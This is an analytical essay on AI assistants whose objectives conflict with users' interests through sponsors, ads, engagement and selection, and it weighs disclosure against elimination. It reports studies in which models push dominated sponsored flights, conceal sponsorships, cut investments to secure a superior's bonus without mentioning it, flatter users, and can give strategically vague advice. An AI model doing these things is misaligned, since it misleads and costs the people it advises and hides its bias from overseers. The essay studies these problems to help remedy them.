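# Disclosure and elimination as remedies for AI objectives that conflict with users' interests

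## What a conflicted AI objective is, and the two remedies

An adviser has a conflict of interest when what pays the adviser differs from what is best for the person advised. A broker who earns a commission on one fund and nothing on another has this conflict, and so does a doctor who owns shares in the laboratory that runs her patients' tests. An AI assistant can put its users in the same position as the broker's clients. The company that builds or deploys the assistant, called the provider here, decides how to train and instruct it, and some answers earn the provider more than others.

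Finance and medicine have long relied on two remedies for conflicts of interest. Disclosure means telling the person about the conflict and leaving her to judge the advice accordingly. Elimination means removing the conflicting interest so that it can't bias the advice. Both remedies carry over to AI systems, but what each would change inside the system needs to be defined carefully.

### The objective of a language model

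A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and most other AI assistants, produces text a fragment at a time. Its developers first train it to predict the next fragment in a very large collection of writing. The resulting model can continue almost any text but does not yet give good advice, so they train it further. In a common method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare sample answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the ones they preferred.

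After training, the provider or a business customer can give the model further direction through a system prompt, a set of written instructions that comes before the conversation and that the user normally does not see. Companies also select among candidate versions of a model, keeping the one that does best on whatever they measure, which might be accuracy or how many users return the following week.

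A system's objective is whatever training, instructions and selection together push it to achieve, whether or not anyone wrote that down. For example, a model can end up favouring a company's partners even if no engineer told it to, because the company kept a version that happened to favour them and brought in more revenue as a result.

Users cannot easily notice any of this. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, that users may not know about the instructions a business has given the model, and that their goals may differ from the business's. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, adds that users cannot see the training data, evaluation procedures or revisions, so they cannot check for themselves whose interests a system serves.

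*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want of them, as involving four parties: the AI system, the user, the developer and society. Discussions of alignment often consider only one person and one machine. On the four-party account, a system can work exactly as its developer intended and still be misaligned, for instance because it disproportionately favours the developer at the user's expense. It might do this by manipulating the user to serve the developer's goals.

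### A simple formula

Suppose an assistant has to recommend one of several options. Let u be the value of an option to the user, and r the provider's gain if the user takes it. The simplest description of a conflicted system is that it picks the option with the highest

u + λr

where λ (the Greek letter lambda) is the weight on the provider's gain. At λ = 0 only the user's value counts. At λ = 1 a unit of gain to the provider counts for as much as a unit of value to the user.

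Suppose an assistant can recommend one of two flights. Flight A is worth 10 to the traveller and earns the provider nothing, so u = 10 and r = 0. Flight B is worth only 7 to her because it costs more or leaves at a worse hour, but the airline pays the provider a commission, so u = 7 and r = 5. Flight A scores 10 whatever λ is, while flight B scores 7 + 5λ, which exceeds 10 once λ exceeds 0.6. Below that weight, the assistant recommends flight A, as an assistant with no conflict would. Above it, the assistant recommends flight B, and if the traveller follows the advice, she gets 3 less than she would from flight A.

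More generally, the recommendation flips when λ exceeds the user's loss divided by the provider's extra gain, here 3/5. A small λ therefore changes the recommendation only when the user's loss is small compared with the provider's extra gain. For example, a flight C with u = 9 and r = 5 would overtake flight A once λ exceeds 0.2. The rule also limits the user's loss from a flipped recommendation to at most λ times the provider's extra gain. If λ is 0.2 and the provider gains an extra 5, she loses at most 1. Losses of that size are hard for any one traveller to spot, although they add up across millions of travellers. When the best flight for the user also pays the provider the most, λ doesn't affect the recommendation.

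On these numbers, flight B creates more total value, 12 against 10, and someone could defend the system at λ = 1 on that ground. But the traveller asked for advice about her own trip, and she gets no share of the provider's gain of 5 to make up for her loss of 3.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, used a close relative of this formula to analyse how language models choose between a cheap flight and a more expensive, sponsored one that earns the booking company a commission. A sponsored option is one that somebody has paid to have shown or recommended. The researchers scored each flight as β times the user's utility plus γ times the company's, which makes λ the ratio γ/β. The user's utility was the value of the flight minus its price as a share of her wealth, and the company's was a base profit plus the commission. Since real models do not switch at a sharp threshold,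 the probability of recommending the sponsored flight rose smoothly as its score improved relative to the other's. The researchers also included a constant, α, for a model's tendency to recommend the sponsored flight regardless of the utilities. This version fitted the models' choices better than one with a single trade-off parameter. The simple formula can therefore be misleading, because a model instructed to prioritise certain airlines may do so without considering how much they pay.

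A provider includes u in the formula because, as *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) points out, it has to satisfy users well enough to keep them. The two sides therefore share some interests. A provider that recommended terrible flights, for example, would soon lose its users. A few proposed designs make the trade-off explicit. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) describes a scheme in which advertisers bid for influence over a model's internal representations, the patterns of numbers from which it generates text. The pricing rule's objective includes both platform revenue and user utility, which discourages promotion heavy enough to spoil the answers. In most systems, though, λ is only a summary of behaviour, not a value stored in a file.

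### Sponsors, use and approval

In the flight example, the provider's gain comes from a third party and depends on the user choosing a particular option. Shopping sites work in much the same way. *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) notes that many charge sellers a large fraction of the item's price, so they profit more when a shopper buys a more expensive version of the same product. Sometimes the favoured option is the company's own. The same paper cites the allegation that Apple changed its App Store ranking so that a search for music apps put Apple Music first and Spotify 23rd. No third party paid for that ranking, but the gain still depended on a particular product.

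A provider can also gain simply because people use the assistant more. Then r is not tied to a product but depends on whether the user stays in the conversation, comes back tomorrow or renews her subscription. The formula still applies if the "options" are possible replies, such as a frank one that ends the conversation and a flattering one that prolongs it. Lange worries that an assistant optimised for engagement may validate a judgment it should question and may, over time, shift the user's preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. Each reply can look helpful on its own. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, describes the same danger in technology that "optimizes for people's short-term interest to their long-term detriment".

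Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when they are wrong, looks similar to users but can have a different cause. Human raters tend to reward agreement, so training on their ratings produces agreeable models, and Lange notes that this happens whatever the developer's revenue model. In the formula, the fault is in u, because training maximises people's approval and has no access to what is actually good for a user. A provider could therefore set λ to zero and still have a sycophantic model.

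Lange identifies conflicts of interest by what a company measures. Signals that track benefit to the user create no conflict. Satisfaction scores track that benefit imperfectly, and relying on them is at first a matter of competence rather than loyalty. Engagement measures that the company ties to retention or revenue do create a conflict. Lange also thinks a mistake becomes a conflict of interest if a developer knows that its satisfaction scores reward flattery and leaves the problem alone because fixing it would reduce usage. This seems right, but it makes the classification depend on what the developer knew and why it didn't act, which outsiders will rarely be able to establish.

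### Assistants with something to sell

Commercial conflicts in AI advice became a much larger practical matter in 2026. On 9 February, OpenAI began showing advertisements to logged-in adults in the United States on ChatGPT's Free and Go tiers (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). By the end of August, advertising revenue had reached a pace of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). On 21 October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported over 100,000 advertisers so far, advertising in 89 countries, and more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users. Other companies also combine AI with advertising. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) cites Microsoft's ad formats for its Copilot assistant, Google's use of generated answers in choosing which ads to serve, and Meta's use of people's conversations with its AI to personalise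 advertising.

Businesses also deploy their own assistants. Wu and colleagues name the travel and shopping assistants of Expedia, Booking.com and Amazon, which must balance helping customers against driving company profits. In one example in OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a fictional Acme store's system prompt tells the model not to bring up other stores and to steer the conversation to Acme's products. OpenAI considers it correct for the model to comply. Anthropic likewise lets businesses restrict what its models help with, so long as they do not turn a model against users' basic interests. Similarly, a customer who asks the assistant in her bank's app where to put her savings may hear only about the bank's own accounts.

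How much such a conflict matters depends on what role the customer thinks the assistant has. People in a shop expect the staff to sell. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues on roughly this basis that a general-purpose assistant comparing several brands has no reason to favor one merchant's revenue, and that a brand that wants a salesman should run a separate, openly commercial agent. The harder case is an assistant that people consult as a neutral adviser while its provider has a stake in the answer.

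### What each remedy changes

Disclosure informs the user about λ without changing it. If λ = 1, the assistant still recommends flight B, but with a notice attached. The notice may reveal only that the provider has commercial partners. It may also give the direction of the conflict (flight B's airline pays), its size, or its effect on this answer (flight A would otherwise have come first). Whatever its wording, the notice protects the traveller only if she discounts the advice, which means giving it less weight, or correcting it, because she knows its source is biased. If she discounts well, she finds flight A and gets 10. If she ignores the notice, she gets 7, the same as with no notice.

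Elimination sets λ to zero. The assistant recommends flight A, and the traveller has nothing to correct and no need to hear about commissions. However, she cannot see the weight, so she has to rely on the provider's word that it is zero.

Separation, a partial form of elimination, lies between disclosure and full elimination. The provider still earns money from sponsors but keeps the part of the system that writes answers from serving them. OpenAI says its advertising works this way, with labelled ads that are placed apart from the answers and do not influence them. If this description is accurate, λ is zero in the answers, but r remains well above zero for the company, so it still has a reason to let λ gradually rise.

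Lange takes a similar order of remedies from fiduciary law, which governs trustees and others who must act in someone else's interest. A fiduciary must eliminate a conflict if possible. If she can't, she must neutralise it so that it does not shape her judgment, and if she can do neither, she must give up the activity. Separation corresponds roughly to neutralising. Lange thinks neutralising is less secure for AI assistants than for human professionals, because a financial adviser's commission is separate from her advice, while a commercial assistant's engagement metric is closely bound up with its training target and current methods struggle to disentangle them. This objection has more force against the pursuit of engagement than against ads sold beside an answer, where a company can at least try to keep the ad system apart from the one that produces the answer.

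There is an underlying disagreement about what makes a conflict wrong. Lange thinks the wrong is in deciding on a conflicted basis, so a trustee who puts trust money into a venture she profits from is in breach even if the venture succeeds. By that standard, λ = 0.3 is wrong even though the traveller still gets flight A. Someone who cares only about results would object to this traveller's advice only once λ passed 0.6. Experiments can show how often people end up on the wrong flight, but they can't settle which view is correct.

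Elimination may also hurt some users, because r funds services. Ji and colleagues model a monopoly platform that chooses its quality, advertising and subscription prices together. In their model, advertising can fund useful service for people who would get none under subscriptions alone, but users on partly ad-supported and ad-free plans end up worse off. In some settings, a moderate cap on advertising is better for consumers as a group than either a ban or no limit. This result is theoretical, and the cap applies to the amount of advertising rather than to λ. Still, it explains the appeal of disclosure, which, if it works, would protect users while letting the provider keep the revenue.

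Whether disclosure works is an empirical question. It depends on whether a person who learns of the conflict chooses about as well as she would have with λ at zero, or at least better than if nobody had told her. For elimination, the questions are whether a provider can bring λ to zero in a system whose objective nobody fully wrote down, and whether anyone outside the company can check that it has.

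## How a conflict reaches the answers an AI system gives

Whether a provider can reduce λ to zero depends partly on what made it positive. A provider can instruct a model to favour a sponsor. It can also make λ positive without telling the model whom to favour, by putting promotional material into the text the model reads, training the model on users' approval, or keeping whichever version retains the most users or earns the most money.

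### Instructions

A conflict reaches an AI system's answers most directly through the system prompt. A travel company that earns commission from certain airlines can write in the prompt that those airlines are sponsors, and every customer's conversation then begins with that prompt.

Wu and colleagues measured how models respond to such a sentence. In the first version of their paper, from April 2026, they had 23 models act as booking assistants, with a system prompt that mildly encouraged sponsored flights. The sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as the cheaper one, and the researchers treated the two as equally valuable apart from the price. The sponsored flight was therefore a dominated option, meaning that it leaves the customer worse off than an available alternative whatever happens. They also varied how well off the customer seemed and whether the model reasoned step by step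 before it answered.

A large majority of the models recommended the expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time. Models recommended it less often to customers who seemed poor, but 8 of the 23 still did so more than half the time, and only Gemini 3 Pro (0%) and Claude 4.5 Opus (27%) stayed below 30%. Reasoning widened the gap in recommendation rates between customers who seemed rich and those who seemed poor. It raised the rate for the first group by about 17 percentage points on average and lowered it for the second by about 9, although the decrease could be due to chance.

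A rich customer gets nothing for the extra fare, even if she can easily afford it. Models recommended the sponsored ticket less often to poorer customers, but not always for those customers' sake. When the researchers specified that the customer could afford only the cheap ticket, models recommended the sponsored one 21% of the time on average, having inferred that she was unlikely to buy a flight she couldn't afford. When she could afford neither ticket, the average rose to 32%.

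The researchers' fitted model, which is related to the u + λr described earlier, helps to explain what the instruction changes. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5 Mini with reasoning had a baseline tendency of 0.93 to recommend the sponsored flight, and it had no sensitivity to the size of the commission. Gemini 3 Pro had a baseline of 0.09 and responded strongly to the customer's interests. Sensitivity to commission was inconsistent across the models. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from sponsorship itself, so capping commissions might do little to reduce it.

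A provider also can't assume that a model will weigh competing interests as the prompt directs. When the researchers told some models to act only in the customer's interest, many favoured the customer more but not completely, and GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. In another test, the researchers told models acting as a study assistant to promote paid homework services only where the student needed them. The student asked for help with a maths problem that most of the models could solve easily. Every model tried to solve it, but all except the GPT models and Llama 4 Maverick also promoted a service.

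The clearest evidence of what a customer could notice comes from an experiment in which she had already chosen an airline that was not a sponsor. GPT-5.1 with reasoning brought up the sponsored flight anyway in about 94% of conversations, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. (The paper gives inconsistent figures for Claude 4.5 Opus, between 28% and 90% depending on the passage and the condition.) The researchers found no false statements about either flight. Models that mentioned the sponsored flight left out its price 21% of the time on average, mostly because of older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and left out the sponsorship 65% of the time.

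So the customer could usually see that the second flight cost more, but often could not tell why the assistant had mentioned it. Concealing the sponsorship also did not go together with promoting the sponsored flight, so judging Claude 4.5 Opus and Grok 4.1 Fast by their candour would give the wrong answer about which favoured the sponsor more. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the customer wanted, yet when it mentioned the sponsored flight, it left out the sponsorship at least 95% of the time. Grok 4.1 Fast praised the sponsored flight in nearly every conversation and left out the sponsorship in little more than a third.

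A shopper comparing fares can check the price, but she may notice nothing wrong when advice has no price attached or when a product is included in an otherwise useful answer. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, conclude from their research on chatbots trained to carry advertising that companies could easily use such chatbots to manipulate people covertly.

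The rates will soon be out of date. When Maier, Sopa and colleagues repeated the evaluation in May 2026 for *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), they could still reach only two of the original 23 models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The researchers also wrote the prompts themselves, and a real booking company might write gentler or much blunter ones. However, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning made no significant difference to the results, which suggests that they don't depend on one particular phrase.

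### Material in the model's view

A language model bases its answer on all the text it is given. This text includes the system prompt and the conversation, and sometimes web pages, product listings and documents that the provider's software has fetched. An advertisement in this text can affect the answer even if nobody has asked the model to favour the advertiser.

A team led by Mahmud Omar and Girish Nadkarni at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York tested whether drug advertisements affect the drugs that AI models recommend. Their paper, *Pharmaceutical advertising and drug recommendations by consumer-facing artificial intelligence*, appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026. The researchers gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 clinical cases written by physicians. Each case appeared either alone or directly after a real drug advertisement,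 with the patient and the treatment options unchanged (Shryock, 2026, *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*). The models were the versions available in February 2026, and in the main experiment they had to choose among four drugs (Jeannot, 2026, *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude*). The advertisement was clearly labeled as paid content and described the product without asking the model to recommend it.

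The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and in 47.6% with it. In four combinations of model and case, the rate rose from 0% to 100%. Two of these involved dapagliflozin, a drug for heart failure.

The effect varied widely by provider. Jeannot reports that the advertisement raised the rate at which models chose the drug by more than 20 percentage points for all three Gemini models and by between 3 and 18 points for OpenAI's. It had no net effect on the three most advanced Claude models, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. A conflict can therefore enter by this route but does not have to, since some models already on the market in February largely resisted the advertisement.

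The advertisements mostly shifted models' choices among acceptable treatments. They did not clearly lead models to recommend unsupported supplements or plainly inferior drugs. This limits the harm to any one patient but makes the influence hard to detect. A doctor who reviewed a single answer would see a reasonable drug for the condition. She would have to compare many answers with and without the advertisement to tell that it had affected the choice.

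The models' explanations did not help much either. In a subset of responses where the models justified their choice in free text, only 29.9% mentioned the advertisement, ranging from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. Answers that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's arguments, compared with 19.4% for other answers. A patient might read the manufacturer's case for its drug as the assistant's own medical reasoning. The models' stated confidence stayed the same.

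An advertisement could slant the answer even if the formula puts no weight on the provider's gain. It seems to alter the model's estimate of u, so that the model rates the promoted drug as better for the patient than it otherwise would. A provider could truthfully say that it had told its model to consider only the patient, and the answer could still be slanted. Labeling the advertisement doesn't fully inform the patient either, because the label shows that somebody paid for the advertisement but not that the advertisement changed the advice below it.

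The researchers put the advertisement directly into the question, asked only one question per conversation, and did not follow what patients or doctors did with the advice. Separation would avoid the problem if the provider really kept ad text away from the model.

### A superior's bonus

Instructions and background material can also combine to produce a conflict that neither contains on its own. In *Loyalty Capture* (November 2026), So and Imas describe this in assistants that work inside a company. In that case, the interests of the assistant's superior bias the advice, and the company bears the loss.

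The experiment consisted of 5,757 trials on eight models between 3 and 7 April 2026. Each model advised a fictional company on whether to fund an investment. A document the model could see showed that the chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In half the trials the company was on course to exceed that target by $40,000, and in the other half to miss it by $30,000. Cutting a research programme or a marketing campaign would raise operating income by $75,000 or $80,000, enough to make up the shortfall. Two sentences in the system prompt told the model whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. All the models also had instructions to be objective and to consider long-term value.

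Some cuts may be sensible when a company is about to miss a target, whoever is asking, so the researchers compared how much more the models cut when they reported to the chief executive, who had the bonus. They scored each recommendation from 0 (fund in full) to 1 (cut entirely). When the company was about to miss the target, the score rose by 8.1 percentage points for models reporting to the chief executive, 3.5 for those reporting to the board and 4.3 for those reporting to the auditor. When the investment was an equipment purchase, which doesn't affect operating income under accounting rules, the missed target made no detectable difference.

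The central comparison, between the chief executive and the auditor, is statistically weak. The difference is 3.8 points, with a p-value of 0.065, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence looks stronger when So and Imas pool the board and the auditor (4.2 points, p = 0.027). A follow-up is more persuasive. The model always reported to the chief executive, and the researchers varied who would get the bonus. The missed target raised the cuts by 12.2 points when the bonus went to the model's superior and by 4.2 when it went to another executive. The gap went in the same direction in all four models available for that test.

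The models behind the average also differed. Five responded strongly: Grok 3 Mini, ERNIE 4.5, DeepSeek R1-0528, Seed 2.0 Mini and Qwen 3 80B. Their cuts rose by between 9.5 and 18.8 points under the chief executive. The other three, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, showed no such effect. The researchers chose the panel after pilot tests to include both more and less responsive models, so five out of eight is not an estimate of how common the behaviour is. Several of the models were also far from the frontier by April 2026.

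The models often discussed the bonus openly, as though it were one more business consideration. Even in recommendations addressed to the auditor, 41% of the explanations mentioned it when the target was about to be missed. But the models tended not to identify it as a personal interest that ought to be set aside. In one trial reproduced in the paper, the model calculated in its working notes that cutting the research would bring income to $9,845,000 and secure the bonus, then wrote that the bonus should not be the main reason for the decision. It recommended the cut to the chief executive, citing the departure of the lead chemist and near-term risk, and didn't mention the bonus. So and Imas point out that comparing two such texts doesn't establish why they differ. Still, a board member who received only the recommendation would have no reason to suspect a conflict of interest.

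### Training on users' approval

The conflicts described so far come from text that a provider or business gives the model, and someone could in principle delete that text. Training is different because it changes the model itself.

A worked example shows how a slight preference for agreement among raters can turn into a strong habit. Suppose people compare a frank reply with a flattering one and prefer the flattering one 55% of the time. Developers commonly fit a reward model to such ratings. This is a second model that gives each reply a score, set so that the gap between two scores matches the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. Here the gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. They then train the assistant to produce high-scoring replies, with a penalty of strength k for moving away from its earlier behaviour. If training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the odds of the flattering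 reply by

e^(0.2/k)

With k at 0.05, this comes to about 55. An assistant that initially gave the two replies equally often would end up giving the flattering one about 98% of the time, although nearly half the raters preferred the frank one. Real training is messier and usually stops short of the optimum, but it still favors the higher-scoring reply rather than reproducing the raters' division of opinion.

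On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so noticeably that the company began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, OpenAI explained that it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

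That account does not require an intention to exploit anyone. OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings as a measure of satisfaction, which they are. But people's satisfaction with advice can rise while the advice gets worse. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) showed this experimentally.

The researchers first compared 11 models with human advisers. The models included GPT-4o, versions of Claude and Gemini, and open models from the Llama 3, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families, so most are now well behind the most capable models. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than the human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had ruled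 against the poster every time, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute of this kind and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the community's verdict. In the third, 800 participants chatted live for eight turns with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model about a conflict from their own lives. The sycophantic model took the user's side about as often as leading commercial systems did.

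After the live chat, people who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the others, and they were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, with increases of 62% and 43% in how right people felt. Yet participants across the experiments rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the model more and said they were about 13% more likely to come back with similar questions.

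A model trained on these people's ratings would learn to do more of what had misled them. They were also in a poor position to notice the sycophancy, and many described the model as "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it was repeating their own view of the dispute. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. People trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI system, but it swayed them just as much. The labels identified the kind of adviser but did not disclose its bias, so the result is only indirect evidence about disclosure.

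Three limitations call for caution about the size of these effects. The experiments compared approval with disapproval and included no neutral reply, because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. Forum users' verdicts are an imperfect standard for who was right. The researchers also recorded whether people said they would return, but did not observe whether they did.

### Selection by retention or revenue

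To avoid these conflicts, a company could give its model no sponsors, keep advertisements out of its input and train it only on careful judgments of quality. A conflict could still arise when the company chose which version to release.

Suppose a travel company tests ten versions of its assistant on samples of users. All ten are equally good at finding cheap flights, but by chance they differ in how often they mention the company's partner hotels, from 20% of conversations to 30%. If the company keeps the version that brings in the most revenue, it will probably keep the one at 30%. The next ten versions are variations on that one, and the company again keeps the one that brings in the most revenue. After several rounds the assistant may promote the partners in most conversations, although each decision looked like an ordinary choice of the better product. The formula from the flight example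 still applies, but it now describes how the company picks models, and that choice affects the answers users get.

Selecting for retention can favour flattery in the same way. If two versions are equally accurate but people return more often to the one that agrees with them, a test that measures return visits will favour that one. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy because it encourages both adoption and use. Selection also occurred on a small scale in the GPT-4o episode, when OpenAI released a version that users liked despite expert testers' unease.

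Direct evidence for this route is thin, because companies rarely publish which versions they rejected and why. Researchers can look for answers that lean in the developer's favor, but such a lean usually has several possible causes. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), for example, studied logs of patients' conversations with a chatbot before 998 medical visits. When the chatbot discussed diagnostic tests, it recommended them without any caution 94.5% of the time, compared with 7.8% for antibiotics and 3.8% for traditional Chinese medicine. The chatbot, not the patient, had usually raised the subject. Six widely used models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.5, showed the same asymmetry when given the patients' opening messages.

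The researchers consider this pattern consistent with developers' incentives, since a bad reaction to a recommended drug could have legal consequences for the company. But a conscientious doctor with no company to protect would also be more careful about drugs than about most tests. The answers alone are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations. If liability did shape them, the patient undergoes unnecessary tests as a result, and she is even less likely to notice than a customer who can compare two fares.

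Selection is harder for outsiders to study than the other routes. Omar's team could remove an advertisement, run the same case again and count the difference. To test selection the same way, a researcher would need the versions the company discarded and the figures it used to decide which to discard.

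## What a user must be able to do with a disclosure

A notice about commissions benefits the traveller choosing between flights A and B only if it leads her to choose a better flight. To do that, she has to notice the disclosure and understand that it applies to the advice she was given. She has to know which way the advice is biased and by how much. Then she has to work out what an assistant with no conflict would have recommended, and act on her conclusion.

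A traveller who fails at any of these steps usually ends up about where she would have been without the notice. As a made-up example, suppose four in five travellers manage each of the five steps, and success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the others. Only about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) would complete all five, so a notice that most people can read might still help only a minority.

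Some of these failures don't involve arithmetic. A traveller may understand every word of "we may earn commission from partners" and not connect it with flight B. She may also reason correctly and then give in to social pressure. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) reports that a disclosure can lower people's trust in an adviser and yet, because of such pressure, make them more likely to comply. Even a user who makes none of these mistakes can correct advice only if she has the right information about the bias.

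### What subtraction can and cannot fix

Suppose an assistant estimates the value of used cars and adds 10 to every estimate because it earns more on expensive ones. A buyer who knows this can subtract 10 to get the true value. Disclosure works as well as elimination for her because she knows the direction and size of the bias, and the bias is the same every time.

Now suppose she knows only that the assistant may have a conflict, and that its bias is equally likely to be 0 or 10. Her best correction is to subtract 5. Her figure is then 5 too high if the bias was 10 and 5 too low if it was 0. Her average error is therefore 5, the same as if she had ignored the notice and been wrong by 0 half the time and by 10 the other half. She avoids the largest errors, which helps if being wrong by 10 is more than twice as bad for her as being wrong by 5. But a vague notice also makes her distrust an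 accurate estimate, so other providers' bias harms an honest provider's customers too.

A user could ask the assistant how biased it is, but a heavily biased adviser has an incentive to understate its bias so that the user corrects for it less. Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar (2024), in *Communicating Bias*, model this problem and find that a single adviser will not reliably reveal its bias if the listener has only its word to go on. Two advisers competing for the job can both be truthful under some conditions. A user with only one assistant therefore needs some other reason to trust its answer, such as a legal duty with penalties for lying.

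Recommendations are harder to correct than estimates because there is no number to subtract from. Suppose two flights are equally likely to be the better one for the traveller, and the assistant always recommends the sponsored flight. The recommendation tells her nothing about which flight is better, and no correction can recover what the assistant knew. Her chance of choosing the better flight stays at 50%. In tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5 Mini came close to always recommending the sponsored option.

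Disclosing that an assistant is partly biased may not improve a user's choice. Suppose two flights are equally likely to be the better one, and the assistant recommends the sponsored flight whenever it is better and half the time when it is worse. A traveller who knows this can be certain that a recommendation of the other flight is right. A recommendation of the sponsored flight has a 0.5/0.75, or two in three, chance of being right, so she should still follow it. She therefore ends up on the better flight 75% of the time, the same as without disclosure, whereas an unbiased assistant would have put her on it every time. Knowing about the bias improves her choice only if it prompts her to look elsewhere, for example by checking fares on another site.

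### An adviser that expects to be discounted

In these examples, disclosure doesn't change how the adviser behaves. But an adviser who expects customers to subtract 10 can start adding 20. Cain, in a dissertation on organisational behaviour, gives this as one reason disclosure can leave people worse off. Their advisers may exaggerate more, and people tend to discount the advice too little.

Even if customers learn to subtract exactly the 20 that an adviser adds, the adviser can start adding 30, and before long the numbers mean nothing. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, looked for equilibria, in which neither side could gain by changing its behaviour alone. In equilibrium, the adviser in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The closer the two sides' interests are, the more informative the advice can be.

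In the simplest version of the model, the true state s is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The adviser knows s and sends a message to the customer, who does not know s and cannot check the message. The message has no direct effect on either party's loss. The customer then chooses an action a. Her loss is (a − s)², which is smallest when a = s. The adviser's loss is (a − s − b)², which is smallest when a = s + b. Both know the bias b.

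For example, a customer may need some amount of insurance cover between nothing and $100,000, and an assistant that has access to the figure may have the objective of getting her to buy $10,000 more than she needs. If 1 stands for $100,000, then b = 0.1.

Suppose the assistant says "low" when s is below some cut-off t and "high" when it is above. A customer who hears "low" does best to choose the middle of the lower range, t/2. If she hears "high", she does best to choose (1 + t)/2. When s is exactly t, the assistant must be indifferent between the two messages, because otherwise it would gain by moving the cut-off. At that point it would like her to choose t + b. Since it dislikes errors in either direction equally, it is indifferent only if t + b lies halfway between her two possible choices:

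t + b = ½ [t/2 + (1 + t)/2] = ¼ + t/2

Solving this gives t = ½ − 2b, which is 0.3 when b = 0.1. The assistant can therefore tell the customer only whether she needs more or less than $30,000 of cover, so she buys either $15,000 or $65,000.

Adding a third message would not help. The same indifference condition makes each range longer than the one below it by 4b, or 0.4 here. Three ranges would have lengths x, x + 0.4 and x + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 even if x is zero. Once b reaches 0.25, even two ranges don't fit, and the assistant can't convey anything.

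A customer who needs $31,000 of cover hears "high" and buys $65,000, even though she knows the bias exactly and has made no mistake. The advice is not misleading, since customers who hear "high" need $65,000 on average. But her typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about $17,600, compared with about $28,900 with no advice and zero if b were zero. Perfect discounting keeps her from systematically buying too much, but it does not restore the detail that the assistant no longer has a reason to give.

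A customer would do better in this example if she simply believed the assistant. It would ask for the amount its objective favored, and she would buy about $10,000 too much, a smaller error than $17,600. This depends on the bias being modest, because an assistant whose objective was to make her buy as much as possible would take full advantage of her trust.

Language models do not seem to play this game the way the theory predicts. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) told eight models the state, the bias and the payoffs, then had them message a listener. The models typically reported the true state plus their bias, rather than a vague range. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reported numbers were within 0.002 of that sum. A listener who knew the bias could subtract it and recover nearly all the information, so the models gained nothing by exaggerating.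 Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

This is encouraging for disclosure, but it may not last. When the researchers told the models how many ranges the theory predicts, the reasoning models named a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the others did so in at most 0.5%. So the more capable models can be strategically vague, even if they aren't by default. A provider that selected models for revenue might end up with one that exaggerates in ways customers do not correct for. The experiment also gave each model its bias as a single number, which few providers could supply for a real product.

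### When both sides are better off without disclosure

Customers may sometimes be better off not knowing about an adviser's bias, if knowing means they get less useful detail. Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, compared mandatory disclosure with nondisclosure in a model of this kind and found that in many scenarios both the adviser and the customer do better without disclosure.

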